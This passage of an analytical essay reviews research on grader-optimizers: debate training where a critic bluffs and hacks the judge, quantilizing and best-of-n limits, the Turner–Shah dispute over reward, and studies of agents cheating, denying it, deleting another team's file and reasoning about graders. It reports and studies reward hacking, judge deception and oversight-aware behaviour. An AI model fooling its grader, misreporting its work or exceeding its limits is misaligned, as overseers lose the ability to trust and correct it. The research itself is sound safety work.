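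The stability may also be due to slow training, since a slower run takes longer to go wrong. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But when they matched each player with earlier and later versions of the other, they found that both had more or less stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. Accuracy stayed level after that, which counts against slow training as the explanation. A run with the judge alone at the same slow rate would better show whether the stability came from two-player training or from the slow rate.

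### Weaker judges and instructions to mislead

A judge that can solve two thirds of the problems doesn't depend much on the debaters, so Kenton and colleagues weakened it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, Alice fooled the weakened judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting Alice reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a critic alone. Alice's reply had made no difference to the normal judge, whose accuracy was already holding up.

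The debate transcripts were less encouraging than the scores. With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, misquoting Alice or accusing her of misreading the question, and Alice's replies became more emphatic and accusatory. But the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it read all three turns.

In further runs, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction in what she wrote, but training brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. He kept inventing errors and the judge got worse, yet Alice's accuracy still rose about as high as in ordinary debate. Apparently she could win more easily by solving the problem than by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easier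 to train away than a goal acquired in earlier training, and a model with such a goal might also hide it.

Several other remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, Alice learned to exploit it faster than before, because its choices depended partly on things other than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps lowered Alice's peak accuracy and made the decline that followed steeper. In preliminary runs, allowing draws or using a critic that did not learn worked no better than having no critic. The researchers concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

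### When the critic fools the judge

Bob's training also provided some of the best support for the grader-optimizer critique. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. Kenton and colleagues conclude that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

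Bob is rewarded only for turning the judge against Alice, and he earned more reward by exploiting a weakness in the judge than by pointing out weaknesses in her solutions. Competition was supposed to prevent this, but Bob writes last in the two-turn game, so Alice can't warn the judge about him. He can also tailor his attack to what she has written, while she has to prepare for every possible attack.

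Alice can keep learning mathematics if Bob's bluffs often fool the judge, but hardly at all if they nearly always do. Suppose that without Bob the judge would accept 90% of Alice's correct answers and 40% of her wrong ones, so that her average reward is 0.5 higher when she is right. If Bob's bluffs reverse half of these acceptances, whether or not the answer is right, the rates fall to 45% and 20%, and her reward for being right is still 0.25 higher. If he reverses 98% of them, the rates fall to 1.8% and 0.8%, and the difference in reward is only 0.01.

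Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess restored the balance, even though Bob's private reasoning remained unlimited. All three limits gave similar results. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but Alice's accuracy did not drop.

A drawback of the word limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain to a judge that could not have found them alone. The earlier condition for honesty to win was f < dj, where f is the success rate of false accusations and j is the judge's chance of recognizing a real flaw. A word limit lowers f by leaving less room for bluffing, but it can also lower j. The effect on j should matter more for harder subjects.

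A side experiment suggests that j was already low. The researchers fixed Alice's solutions and rewarded Bob for correctly saying whether each was right, which he learned to do reasonably well. They then rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. Bob could evidently learn more about the solutions than he could get the judge to accept, perhaps because his arguments did little to change the judge's verdicts or because those verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

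Instructions did not keep Bob honest either. His usual prompt included instructions to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, but confirming a solution usually reduced his reward. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. He behaved the same way when he was prompted only to make the strongest case against Alice.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest Bob is acceptable. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so they need Bob to attack it as hard as possible, like a defense attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. They also hope that accurate rewards will keep training from instilling bad motives, which these experiments did not measure. The argument makes sense if Alice and Bob are separate models, but in the experiment they were the same network, so deploying Alice would mean deploying a model with a lot of practice at misleading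 a judge. Separate networks would avoid this but take twice the memory. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that Bob's behavior doesn't inspire confidence, and that restricting him may let subtle errors through.

### Why other experiments came out differently

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent training experiment, which also used competition mathematics and a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to fool the judge by condemning every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed with the solver and then attacked in the last turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions while the solver kept improving, which is possible as long as the judge still favors correct solutions over wrong ones.

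Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model had nearly mastered its problems before training, which they think is why the team restricted the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, so its critic had more real errors to find. A critic with few real errors to report can win mainly by bluffing. The word limits probably mattered too, since the other experiment gave its critic several hundred words per turn.

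Researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied the same question in 2026 without training anything. For about $500, they generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then imitated training by choosing the solutions and critiques that did best with a weak judge, which let them vary how hard each player searched. On coding problems, choosing among up to 20 solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, an example of the optimizer's curse with a real grader. Adding one critique removed the effect. Using the most damaging of ten critiques was barely better than using an ordinary one.

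One of the group's published examples shows that a critique can lead a judge to the right verdict with bad evidence. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The critic tried a center with two neighbors, where the formula gives 6, and said the true answer was 4. The judge then put the program's chance of being right at zero. The true answer is 5, so both the program and the critic were wrong. Starting from the center, the first step reaches one neighbor. Each later trip through the center takes two steps and reaches the other neighbor half the time, which adds four steps on average. The judge gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, so it had little means of checking the critic's figure.

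*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) centers on whether judges check what critics tell them. It compares debate with a solver arguing unopposed for its own answer, using five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, again without training. The critic was allowed to agree with the solver. On a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards it.

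In the three successful pairs, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge alone, and the judge worked through the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge mostly summarized what it read. One of those judges checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because the critic's advantage and the judge's engagement were either both present or both absent, the experiment can't show which matters more. A later post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge*, added a mathematics task and described the requirement as a level of capability that the judge must reach.

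The studies disagree most sharply about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found an untrained critic sufficient, while Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from critics that did not learn. Both results are tentative, since Arcadia's main analysis covers only 28 questions and Kenton's DeepMind runs were preliminary. They may also be compatible, because a solver has much more chance to discover what a particular critic overlooks over thousands of training steps than when a solution is chosen from 20 ready-made ones. Choosing solutions one question at a time also can't develop a trick that works on every question, as Alice's did. Tests without training therefore probably understate how much an actor can exploit a fixed critic and how much a learning critic can exploit the judge.

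The findings on replies to the critic are more consistent. Elasky and colleagues found that further turns added nothing, because the judges that benefited had already learned what the critic knew. In Arcadia's experiments, a reply helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs, where letting the solver do more private reasoning worked better than debate. In DeepMind's experiments, a reply helped only the weakened judge. An extra turn seems most useful when the judge still has a lot to learn from it, though formal proofs are an exception.

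### What checkable answers can show

The DeepMind team could see that accuracy was falling while reward rose because the mathematics problems had known answers. Without those answers, the run with the judge alone would have looked like steady progress. A failure in mathematics would also have been strong evidence against debate. Arcadia Alignment argues that a protocol that can't improve answers on checkable tasks will almost certainly not improve them on vaguer ones.

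A success generalizes less easily. Calculation can't settle whether a summary of a political dispute is fair or whether a research plan is worth pursuing, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on such questions. Their judge could also often work out the answer itself. Bluffing was worst in the run with the weakened judge, which is closer to a person overseeing a superior system. However, their task was harder than debate needs to be in one respect, because the judge had to rule on the final answer. Even after finding a faulty step, it might have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong.

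The judge and the debaters also came from the same model family. A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post noted that a critic from the judge's own family may miss the same errors as the judge. A human judge would have different blind spots, and two recent experiments give some idea of them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser did not improve it. AI judges improved less consistently. When not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The results are encouraging for debate with human judges, although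 they were still wrong about two times in five after reading one.

The second experiment, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), tested how easily style sways people. Its 369 participants read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30% of participants could identify the manipulative side. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that shifted the verdict of at least one AI model, a small-scale version of the selection that training would do. The opposing debaters did not cancel the effect, but they had not learned to point out such tricks, as trained opponents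 might.

Neither team trained its debaters, and both used questions with known answers, so nobody has yet tested debate training on a question of value. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, as the correct answers. This would expose arguments that persuade only the weaker judge, but not arguments that persuade both.

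## Whether limited search protects the grader

Turner's argument seems to describe an agent that ranks every possible plan, which no real agent does. In the discussion under his first essay, he wrote that he usually considers at most three plans, and that his choice depends mostly on the habits of thought that suggest those three. If plans that fool the grader are rare, an agent that considers only a few plans may never come across one, so the grader could be safe to use despite serious flaws.

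### The odds of meeting a fooling plan

Suppose a fraction p of all plans would fool the grader into giving its highest score. An agent that draws n plans at random meets at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one plan in 10,000 fools the grader, the chance that a search includes at least one such plan is about 0.03% for 3 plans and about 10% for 1,000. For 100,000 plans, it is almost certain. An agent that always takes the top-rated plan will choose a fooling plan whenever its search includes one, so searching fewer plans does reduce the risk.

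These odds cover a single decision, however. An agent that considers three plans per decision considers 30,000 plans over 10,000 decisions, and there is a 95% chance that at least one of them fools the grader. That may be acceptable if each mistake is as minor as a badly chosen research project, but not if one mistake could be catastrophic.

Wei Dai doubted that such plans are rare enough for a limited search to avoid them. People search narrowly and still fall for scams or join cults, and some crazy ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. He argued that an AI as capable as human society might need to search as much as society does, and would then meet as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that in most of these cases somebody else had shaped the idea to win people over, but he conceded that Dai's examples made him think dangerous thoughts were more common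 than he had thought.

Dai also worried that an AI that searches narrowly would lose to one that searches widely. Turner thought the reverse, because an agent that searches everything wastes effort defending its own judgment against whatever the search turns up. He expected an agent that can think about its own planning to foresee this and avoid searching that way.

### Where the few plans come from

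Shah objected that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because the plans presumably come from a part of the agent that has learned what to propose, rather than being random. If training has made one proposal in ten a plan that fools the grader, three proposals will include at least one such plan 27% of the time. The selection that Turner feared then happens during training instead of when the agent chooses a plan.

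The relevant p is the share of the agent's proposed plans that would fool the grader, and training can push it close to 1. Alice's fake comments in DeepMind's debate experiment are an extreme case, because they spread to nearly all her solutions even though she submitted only one per problem.

### The dispute over Turner's pseudocode

Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing. A model of the world generates five modifications and predicts their consequences, and a component that responds to diamonds scores the results. The program keeps a modification that raises the score and repeats the process. When no modification improves the plan, the program carries it out.

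Shah asked why this wasn't a grader-optimizer. As far as he could see, the only purpose of the suggestions was to raise the diamond component's output.

Turner first compared the program to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which changes a network in small steps that reduce its error. This doesn't reliably find the network with the least error. For example, a small network can end up with less error by learning from a larger one than by training directly. Turner argued that improving a plan bit by bit likewise differs from finding the plan with the highest possible score. Shah accepted the comparison as a description but didn't see how it changed the conclusion. A program that keeps whatever scores better will also keep a modification that fools its evaluator, if someone or something suggests one.

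Shah then asked what change would turn the program into a grader-optimizer. Turner said he would replace the diamond component with one that responds to the predicted output of a diamond grader. Shah pointed out that both versions would use the same planner and search equally hard. The original version relies on the world model to detect a deceptive plan, while the grader-optimizer relies on the grader. The grader-optimizer might work well if the grader gave low scores to plans that would trick or replace it.

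Turner then corrected his answer and said that the planner would change too. He compared an animal-welfare activist with a businessman. They judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning about different things. An agent rewarded in training for high scores from a grader will have learned tricks that work on it and will readily suggest studying the grader's code, while an agent rewarded for making diamonds will suggest ways to make them. The second agent could still hit on a plan that fools its evaluator, but only by accident.

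This improves on counting plans, because two agents can have equally flawed evaluators and consider equally few plans, yet come across plans that fool those evaluators at very different rates because of what they have learned to propose. But Shah noticed that the explanation now depends on how the agents were trained, which Turner had set aside in his case against grader-optimizers. Turner would have to explain how designers can reward diamonds without also rewarding things that only look like diamonds to them. The program doesn't settle this, since its safety depends on a planner that somebody has already trained well. Neither side estimated how often any actual planner would propose a fooling plan.

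Shah also doubted that a planner devoted to diamonds would avoid its evaluator's weak points. He imagined an AI with fleets of diamond factories that thinks of a way to save energy by allowing some impurities, but isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is huge at this scale, so the AI has to work to make its concept of a diamond robust to its own ideas for improvement. Turner answered, as he had about value-child, that this AI would prefer to avoid errors. That preference matters, but pursuing efficiency can still lead a planner to borderline cases much more often than random sampling would.

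### Satisficing and quantilizing

Designers could also limit the search on purpose. A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a threshold, so it doesn't have to find the best-scoring one. Turner objected that a random plan above a high threshold might still be disastrous, because bad plans above the threshold could outnumber good ones.

For example, suppose a plan has 100 steps with ten options at each. If an honest way of making diamonds requires 60 particular steps, the other 40 are free and 10⁴⁰ plans contain it. If a trick that fools the grader requires only 20 particular steps, 10⁸⁰ plans contain it. A random choice among the top-scoring plans would almost always produce the trick. Turner's own example was a plan to write a dangerous superintelligence that persuades the grader. If writing the superintelligence takes fewer steps than persuading the grader directly, far more plans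 will include it. Capping the score at 1 wouldn't solve the problem, since he expected many bad plans to reach the cap.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful limit called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, such as the actions a person might take, ranks the actions by score, and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the top-rated action.

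The guarantee follows from the sampling rule. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so if Q(a) is the chance that the quantilizer takes action a,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

∑ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) ∑ D(a) c(a).

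A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how the grader goes wrong. If one base plan in 10,000 fools the grader, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a fooling plan one time in 1,000, while an agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan picks one every time. The size of the false score makes no difference, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking.

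*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. Turner similarly doubts that any value of q would yield mostly real diamonds if every possible plan is equally likely. In the 100-step example, plans that fool the grader outnumber honest ones so heavily that a smaller q would only make the agent more likely to choose a plan that fools it.

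A base distribution of human plans is safer but makes the agent much less capable. With q = 0.1, the agent would choose a brilliant plan that people think of once in a million attempts at most once in 100,000. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. Ten separate choices with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

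The bound on harm also doesn't quite bound performance. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score may leave out serious harms but can't leave out unlimited benefits. If hidden benefits can be unlimited, a demonstrator's good average may hide some terrible actions, and a quantilizer might keep those and discard the good ones that made up for them. Only plain imitation then has a guarantee. If hidden harm has a known limit, either imitation or ordinary maximization offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

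Carey also compared the methods on three simulated tasks with flawed scores (hopping, driving and pinball). In the hopping task, a robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the agent that maximized this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two, so most of the protection seems to have come from imitating people.

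### Best-of-n and penalties for straying

Developers of language models use two related limits. The first is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this needs no extra training and works with almost any model. An answer can win only if the model writes it, so selection makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. Best-of-n therefore has the quantilizer's bound on expected harm, with n in place of 1/q.

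The other limit is a penalty during training for straying from the starting model. The training objective is

expected reward − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved. A larger λ means a weaker penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer x by e^(λr(x)), where r(x) is its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

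If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can make an answer at most e^λ times as likely, or about ten times for λ = 2.3. If rewards have no upper limit, there is no such bound. The rating of ten million for evaluation-child's blackboard plan would overwhelm any ordinary penalty, whereas a quantilizer would treat the plan as one more in the top fraction. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found a similar danger when reward errors have heavy tails. Methods that choose the single action with the highest sum of score and resemblance to demonstrations are riskier still, and Carey shows that their losses can be unlimited when actions vary continuously.

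Best-of-n can raise the quality of answers at first and then lower it. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, except that the top 1% are worthless answers that fool the reward model. The average quality of the winner is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

This is 0.49 for one answer, 0.81 for ten, 0.36 for 100 and almost zero for 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would average 0.85, because it usually avoids the very top.

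Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under common conditions the true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. If quality rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold and propose stopping there. They also consider a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random but favors higher scores. In their experiments, tuning these methods reduced reward hacking, but the tuning requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known, which people overseeing work they can't check would not have.

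Other remedies have had partial success. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic way of choosing among answers, cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates per choice on models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed their tasks safely 43.8% of the time. Well-chosen soft settings raised that rate by 8 or 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting lost most of the gain.

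All these bounds are relative to the model that supplies the candidates, so they would have done little to protect a judge from the fully trained Alice, whose ordinary output already contained the trick. A penalty applied from the start of her training could have made her slower to learn the trick, but it would also have made her slower to learn mathematics.

According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, weaker optimization is probably not worth the lost performance as a safeguard, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, even where no exploit is within reach. The paper is more positive about myopic training because it leaves short-term performance intact.

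### How the schemes already limit search

Christiano's approval-directed agent takes the top-rated action, so only the size of its action set limits the search. Designers could instead have it sample from the better-rated actions among those people would take, but then it would rarely do anything people wouldn't have thought of. MONA limits how far ahead the agent optimizes for reward, but doesn't restrict its search within each step. It gives up strategies like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose value the overseer can't see in advance.

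When iterated amplification trains the new assistant by imitation, the training adds no search for high scores, though the overseer may search while answering. Imitation also rules out answers that the overseer could not have produced. With approval-based training, developers could penalize the assistant in each round for straying from its starting point, but if every round starts from the previous assistant, the permitted increases multiply. If each of five rounds allows an answer that fools the grader to become ten times as likely, that answer could end up 100,000 times as likely as it was originally.

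Recursive reward modeling trains against a reward model at every level, and the basic design doesn't limit that search. A strong penalty would protect the reward models, but it would also keep the agent's novels close to those its starting model could already write.

Weaker search could harm debate the most, because debate's theorems assume strong players. If Bob considers only three possible objections, he may miss a flaw that Alice learned to hide in training. DeepMind's word limits avoided part of this problem because they restricted Bob's critiques but not his private reasoning.

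## Whether training on a grader's scores produces an agent that wants high scores

Turner and Shah nearly agreed about what these schemes would produce. Shah expected most AI systems that people build and align in the near to medium term to have direct goals, even if developers used amplification or debate to build them. Such a system would pursue diamonds, for example, rather than somebody's approval of diamonds. Turner agreed and added that grader-optimizers were not only a bad thing to design but also something people "thankfully won't get".

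If they are right, the original criticism does not apply to amplification and debate as training methods, because the finished agent has no interest in fooling anyone. But a grader's mistakes during training still affect what the agent comes to care about. Turner and Shah disagreed about how much damage those mistakes do, and so about how much effort researchers should put into improving graders.

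### Reward as a force on the agent

Turner's position comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which concerns a common family of reinforcement learning methods called policy gradients. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, an agent in situation s takes action a and receives reward r. Training then changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α r ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The reward enters only as a multiplier. The agent doesn't have to perceive it, predict it or want it. A positive reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the action, and that thinking may have been about something else entirely.

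Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer that gets reward for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. He argues that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value reward mainly and for its own sake.

Turner has since dropped one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would need to develop early in training, before an agent learns that reward exists, much as people come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. They may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than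 he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one. A system would count against this prediction only if it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been trained or told to maximize reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

### Shah's argument from mistaken rewards

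Shah's counter-argument begins with the fact that value-child's mother instilled his values, using what she knew about good behavior. Nearly every alignment proposal that Shah found promising likewise uses people as a source of information about what is good, and lets that information influence which plans the AI selects. If something goes wrong in that process, the AI will select plans for something slightly different from what is good.

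The developers make one such error when they reward a picture of diamonds. In Shah's other, subtler example, an agent thinks "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" and makes real diamonds. The developers reward it, which is correct judging by the result, but the agent later fills the universe with clear quartz. A grader that examined every stone perfectly would still have rewarded this agent. To prevent this, the grader would have to know what the agent was thinking, which is again the problem of informed oversight.

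A few grading errors can be enough for training to favor an agent that cares about the look of diamonds over one that cares about real diamonds. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 training episodes, a picture of a diamond is easier to produce than a diamond and the grader can't tell them apart. The agent that cares about real diamonds might fail in those 10 and earn 990 points, while the other earns all 1,000. Both behave well in the other 990 episodes, so their scores differ only because of the grader's mistakes.

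Shah concluded that anyone who wants a value-executor, the kind of agent Turner prefers, also needs a grader that is hard to fool. He would use amplification, debate and tools for inspecting networks to check whether an agent had learned a value subtly different from the intended one. On this view, wanting a value-executor is a reason to work on these schemes.

One participant in the discussion replied that developers can instill the wrong thing in either design, but that only a grader-optimizer goes on to attack its grader even when trained correctly. Shah answered that this extra difficulty might be close to zero, because whatever lets developers judge an agent well enough to instill good values would also make a grader hard to exploit. He also saw an advantage in grader-optimizers. Developers have to decide whether to reward diamonds or sapphires before they can instill a love of either,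 whereas a grader can leave the question open and give its highest rating to a plan that helps settle it.

Shah's "close to zero" seems too low, because a value-executor's grader only has to withstand the search that training performs, while a grader-optimizer's grader must also withstand the finished agent, using its full capabilities, for as long as the agent runs. But training can itself be an enormous search, as Dai pointed out about amplification, so building a grader that withstands training may already be very hard.

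### How exact the values have to be

Turner replied that an agent's values don't have to be perfect, unlike a grader that an agent is trying to exploit. People, for example, love their mothers for years without having an exactly correct version of that love. He describes values as influences on decisions that become active in certain situations. One such influence might be the habit of modifying a plan whenever the change would yield more diamonds. An agent that lost this habit would stop adjusting its plans in that way, but it would not necessarily produce a universe without diamonds. Turner also imagined having a value that took over all his decisions whenever he saw a certain QR code and otherwise did nothing, and his life would probably turn out much the same.

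Shah thought these examples involved the wrong kind of error. He was worried that an agent would use all of its planning ability to pursue a value aimed at the wrong thing, such as pictures, not that a piece of the right value would be missing. He also denied that every grader flaw is fatal, since a grader could be robust enough that its particular agent can't exploit the remaining flaws.

They did agree that a careful agent with Shah's present values would probably do about as well as one with the values he would hold after long reflection. This supports Turner's claim that an agent's values can be somewhat imperfect, but it assumes that someone has already managed to give the agent a person's values.

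Turner tried to locate the disagreement by estimating how hard each of them found the two stages of the job. He filled in both columns himself:

| Stage | Design | Turner | Shah, as Turner understood him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the intended kind of motivation into the agent | Grader-optimizer | Very, very hard | Hard |
| | Value-executor | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Choosing the target so that good things follow | Grader-optimizer | Extremely hard | Very hard |
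| | Value-executor | Hard | Hard |

On these estimates, even Shah finds it harder to specify a safe grader than a safe value. The larger gap is at the first stage, where Turner thought it much harder to make an agent want a grader's approval than to make it want diamonds. But he now thinks it would be easy to get a language model to prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. Researchers can test whether training makes a model prioritize reward without being told to.

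### Cheating that may be only a habit

Much of the evidence people cite against Turner concerns reward hacking. He objects that finding a loophole, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests, differs from wanting reward, and he regards nearly all the cheating seen so far as loophole-finding. He points to *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead the model Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

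Cheating rates alone can't show whether an agent wants high scores, because a low rate could come from good values, better graders or an agent that expects to be caught. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which looks more like carelessness about limits than a wish for approval. The spread between models does count against the idea that training on scores inevitably leads to frequent cheating.

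Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. The denials are worrying for other reasons, but they need not mean that the models want high scores, because a model could learn to deny cheating in the same way it learned to cheat.

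In a more informative experiment, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first gave OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b good values by training it to follow a written constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for violating those rules.

In one version, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind had risen from 8% to 82%, while the models with the constitution had reached 60%. After 120 steps, those models had almost caught up. When the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. In a second version, the models trained on programming tasks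 that they could pass by cheating, and they learned to cheat on new tasks too, with or without the constitution.

This mostly supports Shah. The models had already learned rules against the behavior, and training on a bad reward taught it to them anyway. However, their reasoning didn't usually suggest that they were aiming for a high score. They seemed to have learned the behavior itself and to be making excuses for it. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers.

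The results also give Turner some support, because the bad reward did not erase everything the constitution-trained models had learned. After learning to cheat at programming, they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks with obvious loopholes, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful".

### Models that reason about their graders

Some models think explicitly about how someone will score them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the training of the company's o3 model, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. In one example, the model had to fill in a survey for a safety board and reasoned that it must decide what to answer "to maximize final reward".

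Metagaming became more common during training, in both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since in one test reasoning length stayed about the same while metagaming increased. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of this stage and the released version of o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test about falsifying logs, barely changed in an impossible programming task (62.1% to 58.3%), and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test of deliberate underperformance. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the log test or stopped writing it down.

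These transcripts seem to show models explicitly aiming for a high score, but Turner has warned against reading them that way. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in the text it has read. It might also want reward as a means to something else. The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* goes further and questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. The rate of misaligned actions also did not rise along with the reasoning in every test, and in the survey it ended close to where it had started.

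Evidence from inside networks avoids some of these difficulties. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two Claude models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. So the model was using that representation to earn reward, though this result doesn't show what it wanted the reward for.

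### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test trains two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims about what the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, implant the beliefs this way because models often recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. OpenAI's gpt-5.5, for instance, noticed that a grader preference stated in the prompt conflicted with the user's, and sided with the user.

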